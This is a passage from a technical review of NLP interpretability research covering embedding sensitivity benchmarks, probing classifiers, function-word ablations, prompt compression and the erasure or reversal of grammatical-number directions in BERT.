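Other work suggests that the distance between vectors does not reliably reflect a change in meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that text encoders give similar vectors to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and fine-tunes encoders on generated examples to separate them. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.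 In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewrites that preserved the meaning sometimes changed a model's internal geometry more than edits that changed the meaning.

### Adding and removing text in current embedding models

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested five commercial embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's gemini-embedding-001, on whole documents such as news articles and product reviews. The insertion test added meaningless filler text equal to 15%, 50% or 100% of the document's length at the beginning, middle or end. The removal test deleted a continuous stretch of 15%, 50% or 90% of the document.

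They assumed that the similarity to the original should fall according to

expected similarity = 1 − p/(1 + p),

where p is the proportion added or removed. Adding 50% should therefore give 0.67, and adding 100% should give 0.50. The sensitivity score is 1 minus the average difference between the observed and expected similarities.

| Measure | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity (word overlap) | 0.905 |
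| text-embedding-3-large | 0.794 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.794 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.789 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.757 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.725 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Its formula partly explains its success. If a document has n distinct words and the filler adds pn new ones, the Jaccard similarity is n/(n + pn), or 1/(1 + p), which equals the expected value. Jaccard similarity scores 0.94 to 0.97 on insertions. On removals, where this equality doesn't hold, it scores 0.83 to 0.87, and the best embedding model matches or beats it on four of the six collections.

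The bottom of the scale is misleading too. A measure that always returned a similarity of 1 would miss the expected values for insertions by 0.13, 0.33 and 0.50, an average of 0.32, and so would score 0.68. Goel and colleagues describe 0 as the score of a completely insensitive measure. Such a measure would score almost the same on removals as on insertions. Gemini's 0.70 to 0.72 on insertions is therefore barely better than the score of a measure that ignores every change.

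That need not be a defect. Someone searching for a news article would still want to find it if a faulty web page had added filler text. The formula also sets the expected similarity at 0.53 when 90% of a document is removed, whether the remaining tenth contains the main point or a list of names. It is a convention for how similarity should fall and is not based on human judgements.

*SAGE* scores robustness separately, by whether a document with typing errors stays closest to the original, followed by a summary, and then by versions with shuffled words or sentences. This order is also debatable, since a document with shuffled sentences contains every fact in the original and a summary does not. Among the embedding models, Gemini has the best robustness score, 0.319, and text-embedding-3-small has the worst, 0.011, although it ties for first in sensitivity.

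Stop-words can affect such comparisons even when the test isn't about them. Dalla Pria and colleagues ran their analysis on four embedding models, with and without stop-words. GPT-5's answers were more consistent across rewordings of a question than across repetitions of it. This difference was significant in every run without stop-words, but at least one run with them did not confirm it.

### Whether an encoder should be sensitive

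An encoder does better on a grammar test if it registers a missing article, but removing articles should hardly move an embedding used for search, because "Dog chased cat" and "The dog chased a cat" should lead to the same documents. Ranking encoders by distance is therefore meaningless until the experimenter says which changes should matter for the intended use.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes two tasks for systems that work with meaning, finding relevant content and finding text that expresses the same proposition. In the second task, the system must reject a sentence with swapped subject and object or an added negation, even if nearly all the words are the same. According to the title, training an encoder to make such distinctions can reduce how well its searches generalise.

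An encoder can more easily support both search and the detection of grammatical errors when the errors are small. In the first example, deleting an article moves each vector by 0.00125, which is too little to disturb most searches, but a probe still detects every deletion. An encoder can therefore be robust as measured by vector distance and still be sensitive as measured by a probe. Detection would be impossible only under complete invariance, where both versions have exactly the same vector.

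Morph Call calls XLM-R the "most sensitive" of the encoders in its results section and the "most robust" in its conclusion. The first description fits XLM-R's probe scores, which are the highest on most of the inflection tasks. The second may mean that XLM-R detects errors most reliably, but readers would normally take it to mean that its vectors change least, which the layer comparison doesn't establish.

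The same mean-pooled vectors could settle the question. For each encoder, one would divide the average distance between a sentence and its changed version by the average distance between two unrelated sentences, to correct for the vectors lying in a narrow cone. If XLM-R had both the lowest ratio and the highest AUC, both descriptions would be right.

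## Whether encoders use the information that probes find

Neither a probe's score nor the distance a vector moves shows whether an encoder relies on articles or subject number. Experiments that remove or alter this information provide better evidence.

### Properties that the training task does not need

Encoders can retain information that they have no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders on an inference task in which the number of the subject could not help. They kept only the 102,452 training pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject. A property that never varies can't help to choose between the answers:

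P(answer | subject number) = P(answer).

For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole dataset. They then ran SubjNum, SentEval's ordinary probe for subject number, on both versions of each encoder. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Encoder | Pre-trained word vectors, all subjects | Pre-trained word vectors, singular only | Random word vectors, all subjects | Random word vectors, singular only |
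|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 76.6 | 75.7 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Recurrent network, average | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Recurrent network, maximum | 78.6 | 79.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 81.5 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 |

Removing plural subjects from the training data changed the score by less than three points. Starting from random word vectors instead of pre-trained ones lowered it by 8 to 12 points, so much of the information came from the pre-trained vectors rather than from the inference task. Encoders that started from random vectors still scored 67 to 71%, perhaps because a random vector still identifies its word, which lets a probe learn that "are" and "have" usually go with plural subjects.

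The control was imperfect because the automatic labels for subject number agreed with SentEval's only 87.8% of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained in the "singular" data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in an artificial task whose "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b. One string followed from another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The encoder solved the task perfectly, and a probe trained on its vectors was 90.3% accurate at detecting whether a string contained a c.

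This is a simple perturbation probe in which the change is an inserted letter. The encoder did not need to record that letter, but the probe could still detect it. An AUC of 0.97 for detecting missing articles therefore doesn't show that the encoder uses articles.

### Training language models on altered function words

Changing a model's training text is an easier way to test whether function words are useful to it. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 76 million words of English Wikipedia. They altered the 116 function words in six ways. The examples all use the sentence "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden".

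| Variant | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NoFunction | removes all function words | dog happily chasing dog garden |
| FiveFunction | keeps one word per category, such as "the" for all determiners | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden |
| MoreFunction | replaces each function word with ten invented ones | thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden |
| RandomDep | keeps the positions but shuffles the words | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden |
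| BigramDep | lets the next word determine the function word | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden |
| WithinBoundary | moves function words away from the edges of phrases | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden |

They tested each model on BLiMP sentences altered in the same way. They left out 13 of BLiMP's 67 datasets, such as those on agreement between determiner and noun, because the answers in those datasets depend on a function word. The grammatical contrast survives in the remaining pairs. For example, a model still has to choose between "brian thought rebecca criticizing him" and "brian thought rebecca criticizing himself" when the function words are removed.

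The NoFunction model scored lowest, 12 points below the model trained on natural English. Function words therefore help a model learn grammar that isn't about function words. Moving them within their phrases made the least difference, and that difference was not significant in one test.

These scores concern learning. To measure how much the trained models rely on function words, Yang and colleagues removed the words only at test time, in two ways. Masking blocks all attention to and from the function words, so they contribute nothing, but every content word keeps its original position. Deletion takes the function words out of the sentence, which is in principle the harsher change because it also moves the content words closer together and produces sequences such as "rebecca criticizing him" that the model has rarely seen.

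The models trained on natural English, FiveFunction and WithinBoundary lost the most accuracy under both treatments, while those trained on MoreFunction and RandomDep lost relatively little. Yang and colleagues conclude that models rely on function words more when the words are frequent and predictably tied to grammar. That is plausible, though the MoreFunction and RandomDep models had less accuracy to lose because they started from lower scores.

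The NoFunction model offers a way to separate reliance on the deleted words from unfamiliarity with text that lacks them. It is tested on the same input as the natural-English model after deletion, but it was trained on such text. If deletion lowers the natural-English model's score by more than 12 points, missing information alone can't explain the excess, because the NoFunction model performs the task without that information.

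In the model trained on natural English, attention to function words was concentrated in a few heads. This attention was most scattered in the WithinBoundary model, yet masking hurt that model even more. The concentration of attention is therefore not a good measure of how much a model depends on a word.

### Removing small words from prompts

Large language models provide a practical test, because users pay for every token and would save money by leaving some out. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed small words and punctuation from two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k, which hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of other text. The four models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and are no longer current. The table gives the range of accuracy losses in percentage points.

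| Removed | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Stop-words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Stop-words and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Words and marks chosen by GPT-4o | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

Removing articles has little effect on MMLU scores. The effect of removing stop-words is larger than it looks, because the models scored only 36 to 43% on the intact questions and guessing gives 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18 points above guessing on the intact questions and lost 6.5 of those points when stop-words were removed.

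Razzhigaev and colleagues attribute the losses to small words storing context. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors, and this worked best for determiners and punctuation marks. But this is another, very powerful probe, so it shows only that the information can be read from those vectors. A simpler explanation for the losses is that stop-words carry meaning. GPT-4o was told to remove only what left the meaning unchanged or, if that was impossible, whatever contributed least.

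In other studies too, articles were mostly dispensable. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that dropping articles and prepositions, or capitals and punctuation, did essentially no harm to accuracy, whereas adding spoken fillers to the questions made most tested models less accurate. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" has almost no effect on question answering, but removing "a" does some harm. It suggests that models may store intermediate results at the token for "a". A simpler possibility is that removing "a" changes the meaning of phrases such as "a few" and "a little".

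Accuracy also depends on how much text is removed. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), three models got 20 to 35% of school maths problems right when a compression program kept about half of each question. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 66% right when 80% of the text was kept. Models also often failed when compression removed phrases such as "how much" along with the articles and prepositions.

Deleting stop-words more carefully seems to do less damage. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, shortened prompts by 29.6% while keeping negations and question words. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the shortened prompts scored 0.913 out of 1 for similarity to its answers to the full prompts. Similar answers can still be incorrect, though, since a single different number can make a calculation wrong.

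Morph Call's encoders and these language models are different systems, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, probes can detect missing articles almost perfectly from sentence vectors, while removing articles from MMLU questions lowers a language model's score by only about one point.

### Blanking out punctuation inside a model

An experimenter can also leave the input intact and change the vectors inside the network. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the vectors of the full stops and the question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapses, the punctuation vectors are necessary at that layer. They also set all the vectors except the punctuation vectors to zero. If accuracy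 stays high, the punctuation vectors are sufficient.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of a DeepSeek model's twenty-four, and none of Gemma's. So a finding about what one model relies on may not hold for another, even on the same task.

The GPT-2 result is also less strange than it sounds, because a text-generating model produces its answer from the last token, which here is the question mark. By the final layers, the last token's vector has to contain the information needed for the answer, whatever that token is.

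### Erasing the number of a noun

The evidence of use is much stronger for subject number. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) began with a task that a model can't solve without number. BERT receives "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies" and succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". The researchers then erased number from BERT's vectors.

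1. Collect the vectors of many nouns at one layer, with the labels "singular" and "plural".
2. Train a linear probe on them. Its weights, θ, form a direction along which singular and plural nouns differ.
3. Subtract from each vector the part that lies along this direction, as Li and Kim did to remove plausibility from their probe's direction.
4. Train a new probe on the resulting vectors. If it can still predict number, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe succeeds.
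5. Put the altered vector back into the network, run the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

Suppose a singular noun has the vector (3, 4), its plural has (−3, 4), and θ is (1, 0). After the subtraction, both are (0, 4). The second entry, which might represent the noun's meaning, is unchanged. In BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, erasing grammatical number from nouns required removing between 17 and 70 directions per layer.

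The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost on the verb task, depending on where and in which layer Lasri and colleagues erased number.

| Layer | Erased at the subject noun | Erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

A linear probe could predict a noun's number almost perfectly from its vector in every layer, but erasing this information affected the results only up to layer 8. In layers 9 to 12, the vector still encodes the noun's number, but the task no longer depends on it because the information has already reached the position of the verb. The probing score does not show this change because it stays near its maximum in all layers.

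Nouns and verbs also had separate directions for number. Erasing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun directions from the masked verb. This is evidence that the procedure does not damage every vector it is applied to.

Lasri and colleagues then traced how the information gets from the noun to the verb by blocking attention across ranges of layers. Preventing the verb position from attending to the noun lowered performance by only about 10 points, while preventing all words from attending to it lowered performance by up to about 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence, which helps explain why erasing it at the noun or the verb has so little effect in layers 7 and 8.

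### Reversing the number

If accuracy falls towards 50% after erasure, the model may have lost the subject's number, or the erasure may have caused more general damage. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, predicted that BERT would choose the plural verb if they moved a singular subject's vector to the plural side. General damage could not easily produce such systematic errors.

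They found the directions b₁ to b_k in the same way as Lasri and colleagues, by training one probe after another, and scaled each to length 1. A vector h has the coordinate λⱼ = h·bⱼ along the direction bⱼ. The altered vector is

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k).

This erases number when α = 1 and reverses it when α = 2, so with α = 2 the example's (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), the vector of the plural. Hao and Linzen report their main results for eight directions and α = 5, which had the strongest effect. An α of 5 would turn (3, 4) into (−12, 4), much further to the plural side than any real plural in the example. They state that smaller values gave qualitatively the same results.

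The test sentences resembled "The author that the teacher admires is happy", with "is" or "are" hidden. Before any reversal, BERT chose the right form 91.7% of the time. Reversing the vectors at all positions in layer 8 made it choose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. Reversing only the subject's vector in that layer lowered accuracy to 57.5%, so by that layer much of the information was at other positions.

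Where BERT stored the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the subject's number, and changing the vector for that word alone brought accuracy close to zero in layers 0 to 6. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows it too. Changing the subject's vector had no effect there, either alone or together with the vector for "admires", because BERT had spread the information to other positions.

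In layers 10 to 12, directions learned from subjects had no effect anywhere. When Hao and Linzen instead learned new directions at the main verb's position, a reversal in layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding of separate directions for nouns and verbs. The main results also held for 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

Together, these experiments show that BERT uses linearly encoded grammatical number to choose a verb, at least in fairly simple English sentences. Hao and Linzen note that in natural text other factors, such as common word combinations, may also influence the choice. Zhou and colleagues have also used the method to edit verb bias in other language models.

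The results don't carry over directly to Morph Call's Subject Number task. The directions in these experiments separate singular from plural, not intact from changed sentences, and BERT could use number to choose a verb without using any information about whether the subject and verb disagree. The corresponding test would erase the perturbation probe's direction from the sentence vectors and measure performance on a task such as judging whether sentences are acceptable. If performance did not change, the task would probably not depend on that direction.

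### Masking the neighbouring words

Information about one word can spread to the vectors of others, so a word's vector should depend on its context. Ács and colleagues measured how much. Their probes predict a property such as the number or case of one target word from that word's vector. They replaced nearby words with the encoder's mask symbol, trained the probe again and calculated the effect of the change p on task t with model m:

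E(m, t, p) = 1 − Acc(m, t, p) / Acc(m, t).

Here Acc(m, t) is the accuracy on the intact sentence and Acc(m, t, p) is the accuracy after the change. An effect of 10% means the probe lost a tenth of its original accuracy. The table gives averages over all 247 tasks.

| Change | M-BERT accuracy | M-BERT effect | XLM-R accuracy | XLM-R effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | – | 91.8 | – |
| Mask two words before the target | 88.4 | 2.3% | 90.3 | 1.6% |
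| Mask two words after it | 89.1 | 1.5% | 90.9 | 1.0% |
| Mask two words on each side | 86.0 | 5.0% | 87.9 | 4.4% |
| Shuffle the other words | 84.6 | 6.7% | 86.1 | 6.4% |
| Mask the target itself | 75.8 | 16.2% | 80.0 | 12.7% |

Masking both sides causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from masking each side alone. This is probably because the two sides often supply the same information, so the encoder needs only one of them. "Admires" in Hao and Linzen's sentences is a similar backup.

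The formula makes the effects look small because it doesn't subtract the accuracy that guessing would achieve. If a probe for a two-way property falls from 90% to 50% accuracy, it is doing no better than guessing, but the effect is only 44%. Ács and colleagues' second measure, the Shapley value, corrects for this by setting the accuracy with every word masked to 0 and the normal accuracy to 100. It then averages how much each position adds when it is unmasked at different stages.

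For example, suppose the target alone gives 70, its neighbour alone gives 40, and both together give 100. The target contributes 70 if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 65, and the neighbour's is 35. With nine positions, computing these values took 512 experiments per task. In XLM-R, the target word received 54% of the total, the words before it 27% and the words after it 19%. Context therefore accounts for nearly half of what the probe can find, which the masking effects alone would not suggest.

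The results differ widely between languages, though the averages don't reflect this. German nouns rarely show their case, so the preceding word, typically an article, is more informative about a noun's case than the noun itself. Deleting German articles therefore removes information that the encoder needs to represent other words. In Hindi, the word after a proper noun accounts for over 70% of what the probe finds about the noun's case.

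Much of this pattern comes from the languages rather than the encoders. The same changes affected M-BERT and XLM-R very similarly, and Ács and colleagues think the effects reveal more about morphology than about the models. The experiment shows one kind of reliance, since a word's vector loses information when its neighbours are removed. But it measures that loss with a probe, so it doesn't show whether the encoder uses the missing information in any task.

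### How interventions can mislead

Deleting or blanking out words gives a model input unlike its training data, and it may fail for that reason alone. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy was high when they left only the question mark's vector intact, but fell as they restored more of the other vectors while keeping the full stops at zero. Restoring genuine information should not make a question harder, so the model must have been reacting partly to the artificial mixture of zeroed and intact vectors. Mask symbols are safer in encoders such as BERT, which were trained with them throughout, although seldom with several in a row.

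Erasure can also remove information besides its target. Suppose that the first entry of a noun's vector is 1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the second is 1 for a person and −1 for a thing. If all the singular nouns in the probe's training data are people and all the plural ones are things, the probe learns equal weights, such as θ = (1, 1). Erasing this direction turns a singular person, (1, 1), into (0, 0), which removes both properties. A plural person, (−1, 1), keeps both. If the model then chooses the wrong verb for singular people, the cause could be the loss of either property.

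Experimenters guard against this with control interventions. Lasri and colleagues removed equally many random directions, which had almost no effect beyond the input layer. This control is fairly weak because a random direction seldom coincides with anything the model uses. Hao and Linzen used a better one. They applied their reversal to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Applying the reversal along eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by 53.

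An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because it may not have removed the information. Ravichander and colleagues tried to remove information about the letter c from their encoder by penalising it whenever a second classifier could detect the letter. That classifier ended up no better than guessing, but a newly trained one still detected the c with at least 94% accuracy. Linear erasure can also leave information behind, since a model may encode a property in a way that no linear probe can find. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that their method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but can't rule it out.
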